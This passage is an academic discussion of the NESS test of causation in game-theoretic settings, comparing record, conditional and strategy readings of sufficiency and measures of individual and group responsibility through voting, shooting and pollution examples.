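Each walker is necessary to two sets, the pairs that include that walker. These counts sum to six, so each walker has a degree of 1/3. If a child picked up twigs during the rescue, every pair would appear twice in the count, once with the child and once without, so the walkers' shares would stay the same and the child's would be zero.

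The choice between the weak and the strong test now makes a difference. In another example, a committee of five adopts a proposal if member 1 votes for it, or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote for it. The minimal sufficient sets are member 1 alone and the four trios of the others. Member 1 is in one of these sets and each of the others is in three. If we count only minimal sets, the shares are therefore 1/13 for member 1 and 3/13 for each of the others, even though only member 1 could have carried the proposal alone.

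The weak test counts larger sets too. Member 1's vote is necessary to any set that contains it and at most two other votes. There is one such set with no other votes, four with one and six with two, which makes 11. Each other member's vote is still necessary to only three sets, the trios that include that member but not member 1. The sum is 11 + 4 × 3 = 23, so member 1 gets 11/23 and each other member gets 3/23. Braham and van Hees prefer the weak test for this reason.

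The measures from the previous section give different results again for this vote:

| Measure | Member 1 | Each other member |
|---|---|---|
| Share of minimal sufficient sets | 1/13 | 3/13 |
| Degree of causation | 11/23 | 3/23 |
| Shapley share | 3/5 | 1/10 |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The last row gives everyone the same figure because two other members must switch before any member's vote becomes decisive. The Shapley share is weighted even more towards member 1 than the degree of causation is. Blocking the proposal would have required member 1 and two others, so member 1 makes the difference in every order in which at least two others join first.

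Braham and van Hees considered an index based on the Shapley value but rejected it. Shapley derived the value partly from an additivity axiom, which concerns what happens when two separate games are combined. Braham and van Hees see no reason to expect the causal shares in the combined game to follow from those in the original two, since the combined game has a different causal structure.

Their own measure, the degree of causation, is closely related to the normalized Penrose–Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power. For each voter, that index counts the winning coalitions that would lose without that voter, and divides this count by the sum of the counts for all voters. The index usually describes what voters could do under a voting rule. The degree of causation applies the same calculation to the actions people took in one completed play, and treats a set of actions as "winning" if it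 was sufficient for the outcome.

The measure is more general than the index because it allows one person to perform several actions. Suppose three firms each dump a different toxin into a river, and any one of the toxins would kill all the fish. Each firm has a share of 1/3. If the first firm takes over the third and keeps dumping both toxins, the simple calculation gives the two remaining firms 1/2 each, even though the same three toxins enter the river. Braham and van Hees therefore calculate shares as if each action belonged to a separate player, then add up the shares of each firm's actions. The first firm now has 2/3 and the second 1/3, so the merger does not erase the third firm's contribution.

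They use the same method for quantities of a single toxin. One firm dumps two litres, another dumps half a litre, and one litre is enough to kill the fish. They divide this into five half-litre actions, any two of which are sufficient. The first firm performs four of the five and gets 4/5, and the second gets 1/5, even though it could neither have killed the fish alone nor saved them.

Halpern discusses a similar example from Wright, in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. He thinks the second defendant's discharge was a cause if the first had a tap that could release any whole number of units, but not if the first had only a switch that released 15 units or none. Dividing the discharges into 28 separate units gives shares of 15/28 and 13/28, which makes sense with the tap. With the switch, the first defendant could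 not have released only some of the 15 units, so the shares should be 1 and 0.

### The test in logics of agency

Logicians have their own way of expressing that a group's choices force an outcome. In "seeing to it that" logic, or stit logic for short, the formula [G stit]φ is true if the actual choices of group G guarantee φ whatever everyone else does. This is the same relation as sufficiency in a one-shot game. A player *i* therefore passes the NESS test for φ if, for some group G,

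[G stit]φ is true and [G without *i* stit]φ is false.

Two simpler tests are special cases of this formula. If G contains only *i*, the formula describes a player who alone guaranteed an avoidable outcome. If G contains all the players, it describes a but-for cause, since the others' choices did not guarantee the outcome. The NESS test allows both of these groups and any in between, so anyone who is a cause on either simpler test also passes it. The philosopher Hein Duijf uses a logic of this kind to compare possible conditions for moral responsibility. Beckers notes that Duijf surveys these conditions and their logical relations without defending one of them, and that the causal part of Duijf's analysis, like that of Braham and van Hees, covers only direct causation.

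Sergot (2021) applies the idea to groups. In his version of the three-vote example, a bomb goes off if any two of three people press their buttons, and all three do. He calls a group necessary if everybody's choices together guarantee the outcome but the choices of those outside the group do not. He then connects two ways of looking for causes by stating that a person belongs to one of the smallest sufficient groups exactly when they belong to one of the smallest necessary groups.

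In the bomb example, the smallest sufficient groups and the smallest necessary groups are the same three pairs. They differ in the previous section's secret election, which one candidate lost by four votes to seven. There, the smallest sufficient groups are the seven sets of six majority voters, and the smallest necessary groups are the 21 pairs of majority voters. But each of the seven majority voters belongs to groups of both kinds, and nobody else belongs to either.

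In a one-shot game without chance moves, these smallest necessary groups are exactly the responsible coalitions that Baier, Funke and Majumdar define. So a player passes the NESS test if and only if the player belongs to a responsible coalition, even though the NESS test concerns groups that forced the outcome and responsible coalitions are groups that could have avoided it. To see why, take any member of a responsible coalition. The choices of the players outside the coalition do not guarantee the outcome, but they do once this member's choice is added. Otherwise the rest of the coalition could have avoided the outcome alone, and the coalition would not have been the smallest possible. The member's choice is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set. The converse holds for similar reasons.

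Sergot's other example is the 2016 Brexit referendum, where he lists both leave voters and abstainers as contributors to the result. The leave voters were a minority of eligible voters, so their votes alone did not guarantee the result, because everyone else could have voted to remain. A sufficient set must also include enough abstainers, and each abstainer is necessary to some such set.

The same problem arises with bystanders. Suppose Alice shoots and kills Dan while Beth, who could have knocked Alice's arm aside, stands frozen with fear. Alice's shot did not guarantee Dan's death, since Beth could have prevented it, so in ordinary stit logic Alice did not see to it that Dan died. The NESS test corrects this, because the shot and Beth's standing still are together sufficient for Dan's death, and without the shot they would not be. But the same is true of Beth's standing still, so the test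 treats Beth the same way as Alice.

A richer logic can separate them by recording which kinds of action oppose which others, as knocking someone's arm aside opposes that person's shooting. An action's expected result is whatever would follow whenever nothing opposes it. Dan's death is an expected result of Alice's shooting but not of Beth's standing still. If a cause must pass the NESS test and have the outcome as an expected result, only Alice's act qualifies. The modeller uses common sense to decide which actions oppose each other.

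### Plans that depend on earlier moves

All of these versions assume that a player's strategy is just what the player did. Braham and van Hees warn that their test goes wrong when a strategy depends on someone else's move. In their example, one assassin can poison a victim in the morning, and a second can shoot the victim in the afternoon. The second can tell whether the victim has been poisoned, and plans to shoot only if the victim has not been. The first uses the poison, the second never fires, and the victim dies.

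The second assassin's strategy guarantees the death whatever the first does, so it is a sufficient set on its own and counts as a cause under the test, even though the second assassin did nothing to the victim. Braham and van Hees conclude that the test gives convincing results only for actions that players actually performed, and that analysing cases like this one requires the game tree.

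## The test for decisions made at information sets

Braham and van Hees have trouble with the second assassin because they build sufficient sets out of strategies, and a strategy can include plans that nobody carried out. Heitzig and Hiller build sufficient sets out of decisions instead. They sketch this version of the NESS test in less than a page, without proofs, and list several properties that it "probably" has.

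### The definition

Suppose a play has ended badly, and let R be its record. For any end *w* of the tree, let R(*w*) be the record of the path to *w*. The definition then runs as follows:

- An end *w* is compatible with a set D of decisions if R(*w*) contains every decision in D.
- A set D of decisions from R is sufficient if every end compatible with D is bad.
- A decision *d* in a sufficient set D is necessary for its sufficiency if D without *d* is not sufficient.
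- A decision is a NESS-cause of the bad outcome if it is necessary for the sufficiency of at least one set of decisions from R.
- A group is NESS-responsible if at least one of its members took a decision that was a NESS-cause.

In the secret ballot, the test gives the same results as in the one-shot game. For example, the yes votes of A and B together are compatible with two ends, both bad. A's yes vote alone is also compatible with the end where B and C both vote no, which is not bad.

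Adding decisions to a set can only rule out ends, so a sufficient set stays sufficient when it grows. The empty set is compatible with every end, so it is sufficient only if the tree has no acceptable end. In that case, no decision is necessary and nobody causes anything.

Halpern's complaint that the NESS test leaves "sufficient" undefined does not apply here, because the tree already gives the outcome of every combination of choices. The modeller uses knowledge of what poisons and bullets do when drawing the tree.

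Under this definition, keeping a decision fixed means supposing that play reached its information set and that the player took the action there. Supposing that play reached the information set is harmless when everyone moves exactly once and sees nothing, but not when players see earlier moves.

### Two people who cannot see each other

Hiller and Heitzig (2021), in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, describe two games with the same game tree. In both, Ida moves first, and Jon moves second without seeing what Ida did. In the stone game, each can throw a stone at a window, and one stone is enough to break it. In the gun game, Ida can secretly load a gun, and Jon can then fire it at a victim.

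| Ida | Jon | Stone game | Gun game |
|---|---|---|---|
| throws / loads | throws / fires | window breaks | victim dies |
| throws / loads | does nothing | window breaks | victim lives |
| does nothing | throws / fires | window breaks | victim lives |
| does nothing | does nothing | window survives | victim lives |

Suppose Ida and Jon each throw a stone. Ida's throw is a sufficient set on its own, because it is compatible with two ends and the window breaks in both. The empty set is not sufficient, because it is also compatible with the end where nobody throws. Ida's throw is therefore a cause. The same argument applies to Jon's throw, because his two decision points form one information set, so "Jon throws" is a single decision compatible with either choice by Ida.

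Now suppose Ida loads the gun and Jon fires it. Neither decision is sufficient alone, because the victim lives if Jon does nothing or if the gun is empty. Together they are sufficient, and each is necessary, so again both people are causes.

Hiller and Heitzig would hold Jon fully responsible for throwing, because he had to allow for the possibility that no other stone was on its way. They hold someone who fires an empty gun responsible for the same reason. The NESS test supports them in the stone game but not in the case of the gun, where no bad outcome occurs. The but-for test gives the same result for the gun but finds no cause in the stone game.

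The tree could just as well show Jon's throw first. A record is an unordered set of decisions, so each end would have the same record and the verdicts would stay the same. This is true whenever neither of two players can see the other's move. The test avoids the fault that Baier and colleagues found in the 2019 definition, under which the player who came second in the tree was to blame.

### A list for each acceptable outcome

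Searching through every set of decisions is slow when the record is long. The definition allows a shortcut, which Heitzig and Hiller do not mention. For each acceptable end *w*, list the actual decisions that are missing from its record:

L(*w*) = the decisions in R that are not in R(*w*).

Call a list minimal if it contains no smaller list. Two facts then follow from the definition:

1. A set of actual decisions is sufficient exactly when it meets every list, meaning that it shares at least one decision with each.
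2. A decision is a cause exactly when it lies in a minimal list.

The stone game has only one acceptable end, in which nobody throws. Both throws are missing from its record, so they form the only list and both are causes. The gun game has three acceptable ends, whose lists are Jon's firing, Ida's loading, and the two together. The third list is not minimal because it contains the other two, but each decision alone is a minimal list, so both are causes.

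The secret ballot has four acceptable ends:

| Acceptable end | Actual yes votes missing from it | Minimal list? |
|---|---|---|
| only A votes yes | B, C | yes |
| only B votes yes | A, C | yes |
| only C votes yes | A, B | yes |
| nobody votes yes | A, B, C | no |

Each of the three votes is in a minimal list. If C had actually voted no, the end where only A votes yes would lack just B's vote, and the end where only B votes yes would lack just A's. Every other list would contain A's or B's vote and so would not be minimal, which means C's no vote would not be a cause.

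The first fact is easy to prove. A set D fails to be sufficient exactly when it is compatible with some acceptable end *w*. This means that R(*w*) contains all of D, or equivalently that D is disjoint from L(*w*).

For the second, start with a minimal list L and any decision *d* in it. Let D consist of *d* and all the actual decisions outside L. D meets L because it contains *d*. Because L is minimal, every other list includes a decision outside L, so D meets that list too. Since D meets every list, it is sufficient. Without *d*, it contains no decision in L and is no longer sufficient, so *d* is a cause.

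In the ballot example, we might take the list of A's and B's votes and let *d* be A's vote. D then consists of A's and C's votes. Those two votes are enough to pass the proposal, but C's vote alone is not.

Conversely, suppose *d* is necessary for the sufficiency of some set D. Without *d*, D misses at least one list L. With *d*, it meets L, so *d* is the only decision in both D and L. L contains a minimal list (possibly L itself), which D must also meet. They can only share *d*, so *d* lies in a minimal list.

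### Causes as parts of a minimal change

The shortcut also gives the NESS test a counterfactual reading. A list contains the actual decisions that are absent on the path to some acceptable outcome, while all the other actual decisions still stand. It therefore describes a change to the actual decisions, and it is minimal if that change cannot be made smaller. So a decision is a cause exactly when it belongs to a minimal change that allows an acceptable outcome. In a game where each player moves once without seeing the others' moves, a decision is a but-for cause exactly when it forms a minimal list by itself.

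Wright has insisted that the NESS test is not counterfactual. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) reports that he distinguishes the weak necessity of an element within a sufficient set from the strong necessity of counterfactual dependence. An abstract example in that paper has the same structure as the following case. A runaway wagon can reach a village by a north or south track. A signaller sends it north. Each track has a keeper who could block it, but neither does, and none of the three can see what the others are doing. The wagon hits the village.

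The signaller's choice and the north keeper's inaction are together sufficient for the crash. The keeper's inaction alone is not sufficient, because the wagon might have gone south and met a blocked track. The signaller is therefore a cause, even though the wagon would in fact have reached the village by the south track too.

The crash depends on the signaller's and the south keeper's decisions together, though Wright is correct that it does not depend on the signaller's alone. The village would have been safe if the wagon had gone south and the south keeper had blocked the track. These two decisions form one minimal list, and the north keeper's inaction forms the other. So weak necessity in a game tree is still a kind of counterfactual dependence, on several decisions at once.

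The example also exposes a weakness in the definition. The south keeper is in a minimal list and so counts as a cause, although the wagon never went near the south track. With both tracks open, the wagon would arrive whichever way the signaller sent it, so the two keepers' inaction is a sufficient set. Many people would say the south keeper removed a safeguard but had no part in this crash. The definition can't make that distinction because it depends only on which ends are bad, not on how the wagon got there.

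### How much work the shortcut saves

Suppose the record has *k* decisions and the tree has *m* acceptable ends. Applying the definition directly may require examining 2ᵏ sets. The shortcut requires only writing down *m* lists and comparing them in pairs, which takes roughly *m*²*k* steps and is therefore polynomial in the size of the tree.

The difference is largest in long, thin trees. Suppose 40 people take turns, each able to stop a process or let it continue, and it ends badly only if nobody stops it. The tree has 41 ends. A record of 40 decisions has more than a trillion subsets, while the 40 lists make only 780 pairs.

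A set that contains at least one element of every set in a collection is called a hitting set, so the sufficient sets are the hitting sets of the lists. *The minimal hitting set generation problem* (Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona, 2016), a survey, describes a similar problem in engineering. In Reiter's 1987 theory of fault diagnosis, each failed operation of a machine gives a list of the components involved, and a diagnosis is a minimal set of components that includes at least one from every list.

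The survey also states a duality. If we take the minimal hitting sets of a collection, and then the minimal hitting sets of those, we get back the collection's minimal members. The minimal sufficient sets and the minimal lists therefore determine each other. In the committee of five from the previous section, the minimal sufficient sets were member 1 alone and the four trios of the others. To defeat the proposal, member 1 and two others would have had to vote no, so there are six minimal lists, each containing member 1 and a pair of the others. A set that shares a member with all six must contain either member 1 or at least three of the others, so the minimal such sets are the same five sufficient sets. Sergot's statement about smallest sufficient and smallest necessary groups is an instance of this duality.

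Finding all the minimal sufficient sets can be much harder than finding the causes. Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa (2026) showed that, under a standard assumption called the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm can find all minimal hitting sets in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and output. Mary (2026) builds on their proof in *Lower Bounds for Minimal-Transversal Enumeration of Bounded-Dimension Hypergraphs*, showing that some of the difficulty remains even when the lists are short. There are algorithms that run in time polynomial in the number of hitting sets, but the exponent has to grow in proportion to the length of the longest list. The shortcut avoids this difficulty because it never produces the sufficient sets, but this also means it can't help with Braham and van Hees's degrees of causation, which require counting them.

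### Larger groups and merged decisions

Heitzig and Hiller compare measures of responsibility using axioms, which are properties a good measure might be expected to have. They think their NESS test probably satisfies five axioms that do not involve chance. The stone game already confirms one of them, that a thrower is fully responsible even if another stone would have broken the window.

Two other properties follow directly from the definition. A group is responsible if at least one member made a decision that was a cause, so a group is never less responsible than a smaller group within it. Three of the four graded measures in the same paper lack this property. Treating two members of a group as a single player does not change the decisions or the records, so the group's responsibility also stays the same.

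The fourth axiom lets us merge two consecutive decisions by one player into one without changing anyone's responsibility, provided the player knows exactly where in the tree each occurs. Heitzig and Hiller give the example of someone who turns left or right and then stops at 45 or 90 degrees, which is more naturally a single choice among four turns. They are less sure about merging the decisions of someone who sees a stranger having a heart attack, hesitates, reconsiders and then walks on, since that person has arguably failed twice.

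The NESS test does not always satisfy this axiom. Suppose a plant manager can keep a waste tank closed or open it, and after opening it can run the pump at half or full power. A worker by the river, who sees none of this, either shuts a sluice or leaves it open. The waste reaches the river if the pump runs at full power, or if it runs at half power and the sluice is open. The manager opens the tank and chooses full power, the worker leaves the sluice open, and the waste pollutes the river.

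There are three acceptable ends:

| Acceptable end | List with two separate decisions | List with one merged decision |
|---|---|---|
| tank closed, sluice open | opens tank, full power | full power |
| tank closed, sluice shut | opens tank, full power, sluice open | full power, sluice open |
| half power, sluice shut | full power, sluice open | full power, sluice open |

With separate decisions, the first and third lists are minimal, so the worker is a cause. This is because opening the tank and leaving the sluice open are together sufficient, whatever the power. If the manager instead has a single dial marked "closed", "half" and "full", none of the recorded decisions is simply to open the tank. The manager's choice of "full" is then the only minimal list, and the worker is not a cause.

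Part of the axiom still holds. Merging a player's decisions never changes the verdict on that player or on any group that includes them. It can mean that other players no longer count as causes, as with the worker, but it can never turn them into causes.

This follows because a group is free of causes exactly when every list contains a list with none of the group's decisions in it. If the group includes the player, such a list contains neither of the two decisions, so merging them changes neither the list nor which other lists contain it. If the group does not include the player, any list that contained another before the merger still contains it afterwards, so a group that was free of causes remains so.

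The manager is therefore responsible in both versions of the plant, but the worker's responsibility depends on whether the plant has a valve and a pump switch or a single dial. The verdict on Halpern's defendant with the 13 units of effluent similarly depended on whether someone else had a tap or a switch. This dependence is harder to defend here, because the manager has the same three courses of action in both versions of the plant.

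### Is somebody always responsible?

The fifth axiom rules out what Heitzig and Hiller call responsibility voids. If a game has no chance moves and at least one acceptable end, then each bad outcome must have some group responsible for it. The NESS test satisfies this axiom if no play passes through the same information set twice.

The proof uses the lists again. The path to any acceptable end leaves the actual play at some decision point, where the player takes a different action. If that path never returns to the same information set, its record does not include the action actually taken there. Every list therefore has at least one member. Some list is minimal, and the decisions in it are causes.

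Without the proviso, the result can fail even with one player. A driver needs to take the second of two identical motorway exits, but at each exit cannot remember whether they have already passed one. The two exits therefore form one information set. The driver leaves at the first exit and ends up on a dangerous road, so the record contains one decision, to leave. The safe path contains that decision too, along with the decision to drive on. It therefore lacks none of the recorded decisions, and its list is empty. No set can meet an empty list, so the driver's decision is not sufficient and nobody has caused the outcome.

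Game theorists usually exclude such cases by assuming perfect recall. *A Characterization of Nash Equilibrium in Behavioral Strategies through Local Sequential Rationality* (2025) defines this to mean that a player has gone through the same sequence of information sets and actions before every point in an information set. The driver has done nothing before the first exit and has driven on before the second, so the two exits could not be in the same information set. The proof needs less than perfect recall, since players may forget other things as long as they never face the same information set twice.

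A later paper, *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021), adds a stronger axiom, which requires that some individual be responsible. The but-for test violates it in the secret ballot, where only coalitions could have changed the result. The NESS test satisfies it under the same proviso, because a group can be responsible only if a member's decision was a cause.

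This way of preventing voids can leave players with no sure way to avoid responsibility. In an example from the same paper, two vehicles are about to collide, and they avoid a crash only if both swerve to their own right or both to their own left. If one goes right and the other left, both decisions are NESS-causes, because a change in either would have prevented the crash. Neither player has a strategy that guarantees they won't be a cause. Hiller and colleagues conclude that the same trade-off applies to their own measures. A measure that scores an action equally at all points the player can't tell apart must allow either voids or responsibility that nobody can be sure of avoiding.

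### The decision that made the outcome certain

In the main part of their 2020 paper, Heitzig and Hiller use a simpler benchmark they call strict causation. We follow the play from the start to the first point where every ending it can still reach is bad. If a player's decision brought the play to that point, that decision alone was the cause, and only groups that include the player are responsible.

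In the secret ballot this is B's vote, which completed the majority. In the gun game it is Jon's shot. Ida, who secretly loaded the gun, is not responsible at all, because the victim could still have lived after she loaded it.

In games without chance moves or repeated information sets, the decision that made the outcome certain is always a NESS-cause. The decisions up to and including it are together sufficient, because they lead to a point where every possible outcome is bad. Without the last one, an acceptable outcome is still possible. So in these games, anyone to blame under strict causation is also to blame under the NESS test, and often others are too.

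Strict causation also depends on the order in which the tree shows unseen moves. In the stone game, only Ida is to blame under this test, because Ida's throw makes it certain that the window will break before Jon moves. If the tree shows Jon first, only Jon is to blame. Heitzig and Hiller call this kind of shift counterintuitive when they find it in two of their graded measures.

The same dependence affects their result for the three walkers who free a jogger from under a tree trunk. They report that strict causation makes each pair of walkers responsible for the rescue, but no single walker. On a tree with the walkers in a fixed order, however, the second walker alone would be responsible, because the second walker's help makes the rescue certain. The results differ because, for votes and similar cases, they draw a new tree for each group they assess, with that group's members choosing first.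 Two walkers who choose first can make the rescue certain, but one cannot. Under the NESS test, each walker is a cause on any of these trees, as long as every walker's decision remains separate.

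## What a decision keeps fixed: three readings of sufficiency

The definition gives the wrong result when players can see earlier moves. In the gun game, where Jon fires without knowing whether Ida has loaded the gun, both are causes of the victim's death. If Jon instead watches Ida load the gun before he fires, Ida is no longer a cause under the definition, even though she loads the same gun with the same bullet.

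This is because Jon's information sets have changed. In the secret game he had only one, so "Jon fires" was a single decision, compatible with a loaded gun and with an empty one. When he can see Ida, he has two, and the recorded decision is "Jon fires after seeing Ida load". Every path through the tree that contains this decision also contains Ida's decision to load the gun. Jon's decision is therefore sufficient on its own, and Ida's adds nothing to any set that contains Jon's.

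This consequence follows directly from Heitzig and Hiller's definition, though their sketch does not mention it. Once a player sees earlier moves, the player's information set determines the history that led to it, so keeping the decision fixed also keeps that history fixed. Ida could therefore escape responsibility just by letting Jon see her move.

### Three ways to keep a decision fixed

The rest of the NESS test can stay as it is if we change what it means to keep a decision fixed. There are at least three possibilities:

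- **Record reading:** we suppose that play reached the information set and that the player took the action there. This is Heitzig and Hiller's definition.
- **Conditional reading:** we suppose only that the player takes the action if play reaches the information set. An end is compatible with the decision unless its path passes through that information set and continues with a different action.
- **Strategy reading:** we keep the player's whole strategy fixed, including the actions it names for information sets that play never reached. An end is compatible with the strategy if its path follows the strategy wherever that player moves.

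The three readings agree if every player moves exactly once on every path and sees none of the others' moves. Every path then passes through every information set, and a player's strategy is a single action. This is why the secret ballot showed no difference between the readings.

Mu and Najib use the strategy reading. They take everyone's strategies as given and call a player responsible for an outcome if some coalition's strategies guarantee that outcome but would not without the player's strategy. If there are no chance moves and nobody randomizes, fixing whole strategies turns the tree into a one-shot game. The equivalence for one-shot games then applies, so a player is a cause under the strategy reading exactly when the player belongs to one of Baier and colleagues' responsible coalitions.

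### Loading, refraining and tea

Three small cases separate the readings. In each of them Ida moves first and Jon sees what she does.

In the first case, Ida openly loads the gun and Jon fires it. Under the conditional reading, Jon's decision is "Jon fires if Ida loads". It is not sufficient alone, because Ida could still leave the gun empty and the victim would live. Ida's loading is not sufficient either, because Jon might hold fire. Together the two decisions are sufficient, and both are causes. The strategy reading gives the same result whatever Jon would have done with an empty gun, because firing it would not kill the victim.

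In the second case, Ida throws a stone and breaks a window. Jon also has a stone, but he sees the broken window and doesn't throw. Ida's throw is a cause under all three readings. Jon's restraint is also a cause under the record reading, because his decision is "Jon refrains after seeing Ida throw", and every path that contains it also contains a broken window. The conditional reading avoids this result, because "Jon refrains if Ida throws" is compatible with nobody throwing. Under the strategy reading, Jon's restraint is a cause only if he would have thrown his stone had Ida not thrown hers. This is also a problem, because a backup plan that he never used can make him a cause.

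In the third case, Ida picks tea rather than coffee, and Jon, seeing her choice, shoots a victim. Under the record reading, only Jon is a cause, since "Jon shoots after seeing Ida pick tea" is sufficient alone. Under the conditional reading, Ida is a cause too. "Jon shoots if Ida picks tea" is compatible with Ida picking coffee and Jon shooting nobody, so it is sufficient only together with Ida's choice. Under the strategy reading, Ida is a cause if Jon would not have shot after coffee, but not if he would have, because his strategy would then guarantee the death by itself.

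| Case | Record reading | Conditional reading | Strategy reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida loads, Jon fires | Jon | Ida and Jon | Ida and Jon |
| Ida breaks the window, Jon refrains | Ida and Jon | Ida | Ida, and also Jon if he would have thrown had she not |
| Ida picks tea, Jon shoots | Jon | Ida and Jon | Jon, and also Ida if he would have held fire after coffee |

Most people would probably blame both Ida and Jon for the death in the first case, Ida for the window, and Jon for the shooting. The record reading matches these judgments only for the shooting. The conditional reading matches them for the gun and the window, but it counts Ida as a cause of a death because she ordered tea, even if Jon would have fired whatever she drank.

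### The rule for open play

The record reading's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose that every player sees every earlier move, that there are no chance moves, and that the tree has at least one acceptable end. Let d₁, d₂, …, dₖ be the decisions in a bad play, in order, and let dₘ be the first decision after which every reachable end is bad. This is the decision that made the bad outcome certain. It must exist, because an acceptable end is reachable at the start of the play and none is reachable at its finish.

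Under the record reading, the causes are exactly dₘ and every later decision. The proof has four steps:

1. Each information set is a single point, and only one path leads to it. Any end whose record contains a decision dⱼ therefore lies beyond dⱼ, and its record also contains every decision before dⱼ.
2. A non-empty set of actual decisions is therefore compatible with exactly the ends that lie beyond its latest member. It is sufficient if that member is dₘ or a later decision, and otherwise it is not.
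3. Each of dₘ, …, dₖ is thus sufficient alone. The empty set is not sufficient, since the tree has an acceptable end, so each of these decisions is a cause.
4. If we take a decision earlier than dₘ out of a sufficient set, the latest member stays the same and so the set stays sufficient. No earlier decision is a cause.

The rule has absurd consequences for both late and early decisions in the play. Suppose we extend the tree of the open gun game by adding a point where a journalist who has learned of the victim's death writes either a long obituary or a short one. The journalist's choice comes after dₘ, so under the record reading it is a cause of the death. An obituary is good evidence that someone has died, and the record reading does not distinguish evidence of an outcome from a contribution to it. The rule also excludes everyone who prepared the killing from the causes, provided that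 the person who took the last avoidable step could see what the preparers had done.

Logicians who study responsibility have a notion that keeps only dₘ. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) describes an agent as responsible for "seeing to harm" if the agent's action removed the last possibility of a harmless outcome. When agents act in sequence, at most one of them can do this in any one play. Seeing to harm is the same idea as Heitzig and Hiller's strict causation.

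An example from Mohsen and Naumov shows how much the verdicts can differ. Three factories must each dump a load of pollutant into a lake, one after another and in view of the others. The first can use lake A or B, the second B or C, and the third A or C. Two loads in one lake kill its fish. The first factory chooses A and the second chooses C, so both lakes open to the third already hold a load. The second factory therefore saw to the harm. The record reading adds the third factory, although both of its options would have killed fish.

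The conditional reading instead adds the first factory to the causes, because choosing B could have ended well if the other two had then chosen C and A. But choosing A could also have ended well, if the others had then chosen B and C. The first factory's two options were equally safe, and it would have counted as a cause of this kind of disaster whichever it chose.

That verdict also follows from a general rule. In open play without chance, a decision is a cause under the conditional reading exactly when a different action at that point would have left an acceptable end within reach. The path to an acceptable end leaves the actual play at one point and never rejoins it, so it contradicts only the decision taken there. Under this reading, each acceptable end's list from the previous section therefore has only one member, which makes it minimal.

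After dₘ, no acceptable end can be reached, so later decisions are never causes under the conditional reading. The record and conditional readings therefore share only dₘ. The record reading also includes the decisions after dₘ, while the conditional reading also includes some or all of the decisions before it.

The conditional rule amounts to the friendly assumption that Baier, Klatt and colleagues tried for software systems. It has the same flaw, because in the car accident example it counts the first bystander's help as a cause of the deaths.

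### The open ballot

In the open ballot, where A, B and C all vote yes in turn, B's vote made the result certain. Under the record reading, the causes are therefore the votes of B and C. Under the conditional reading, they are the votes of A and B, since only a no from A or B could have led to defeat.

Neither verdict is easy to defend. The record reading would leave out A even without overdetermination. If B had voted no and C yes, the proposal would have needed both A's vote and C's, but the record reading would count only C's as a cause. Leaving out C is easier to defend, because the matter was already settled when C voted. But if all three had decided beforehand to vote yes regardless, the clerk who drew up the voting order determined which of them would be left out for voting last.

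The earlier results for responsible coalitions also hold under the strategy reading. All three members are causes if each would have voted yes regardless, but only A and B are causes if B planned to copy A and C planned to vote yes only after two yes votes.

More generally, A and B are causes under the strategy reading whatever the unused parts of the plans were. Their two strategies together always carry the proposal, and neither does so alone. C is a cause if at least one of these conditions holds:

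- C would have voted yes after a yes from A and a no from B.
- B would have voted yes after a no from A, and C would then have voted yes too.

The recorded votes don't show how B would have voted if A had voted no, or how C would have voted after each of the three pairs of votes by A and B that did not occur. With these four choices unknown, sixteen combinations of plans are consistent with the recorded votes, and C is a cause under ten of them.

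### What the play leaves out

If Jon would have shot the victim whatever Ida drank, her tea had nothing to do with the death. If he shot because she ordered tea, the victim would have lived had she ordered coffee. The tree and the play are the same in both cases, so a test that uses only the tree and the play must count the tea in both, as the conditional reading does, or in neither, as the record reading does.

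Baier and colleagues give a more elaborate pair of examples of this kind, in which the event to explain is a good one. A bodyguard who suspects poison puts an antidote into someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, the antidote neutralizes it, and the person survives. These events are the same in both versions, which differ in what the assassin would have done without the antidote. In the first, the assassin would have added the poison anyway, and the bodyguard alone is responsible for the survival. In the second, the two are old friends, and the assassin adds poison only because the antidote is already in the cup, to make the bodyguard look important. Without the antidote there would have been no poison, so neither of them is individually responsible for the survival.

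One could object that the tea was not a cause in either version, because Jon was free to hold fire. Someone who accepts this objection can still hold Ida responsible for loading the gun, since the victim's death depended on the gun being loaded, whatever Jon planned. Heitzig and Hiller's general approach lends the objection some support. They hold that players have free will, and that a belief about what someone else will do may affect how responsible a player feels but cannot justify what the player does. They therefore leave the likelihood of other people's choices out of the assessment. If this were also done for points that play never reached, it would rule out the strategy reading and leave the other two, each of which misjudges at least one of the three cases.

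Another option is to count a decision as a cause only if it is one under every plan that fits the play. Under this approach, both Ida and Jon are causes in the open gun case, only Ida is in the window case, and only Jon is in the shooting case. In the open ballot, A and B are causes, while C's vote may or may not have been one. The approach requires no facts about unreached points. In open play without chance where nobody moves twice, it also gives every bad outcome a cause, because dₘ always qualifies. The strategies of everyone who moved up to and including dₘ are together sufficient. Without the strategy of the player who took dₘ, the rest are not sufficient, because that player could have acted differently and those still to move could then have reached an acceptable end.

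But this approach is deliberately cautious, so it does not count the tea even when Jon would say he shot because of it. To do better, we need to know what he would have done otherwise.

### Where the missing facts could come from

In an invented example, the author can state the players' plans, and in a causal model the equations specify them. Beckers adapts an example from Halpern and Judea Pearl to show how much can depend on one equation. One person loads a gun for a second, who does not fire it, and a third kills a prisoner with a different gun. In the original, the third person's shot does not depend on the second person, but in Beckers's variant, the third person shoots only if the second does not. Under Halpern's definition, loading the unused gun is part of a cause in the variant but not in the original.

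Beckers considers this a mistake, because in both versions nobody fired the gun in question. The strategy reading changes its verdict in the same way. In the variant, the loader's strategy and the third person's strategy together guarantee the death, since the second person either fires the loaded gun or leaves the third to shoot. The third person's strategy alone does not guarantee it. So even when everyone's plans are fully specified, the verdict can be one that many people would reject.

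Beckers has a more basic objection to using strategies. Philosophers mostly agree that causes are events, omissions or properties of events. A conditional plan is none of these, so it is unclear what it would mean for a strategy to be a cause. This is a problem for anyone who says that Jon's plan killed the victim, but less of one if plans serve only as background for judging what people did, as the others' strategies do in the but-for test.

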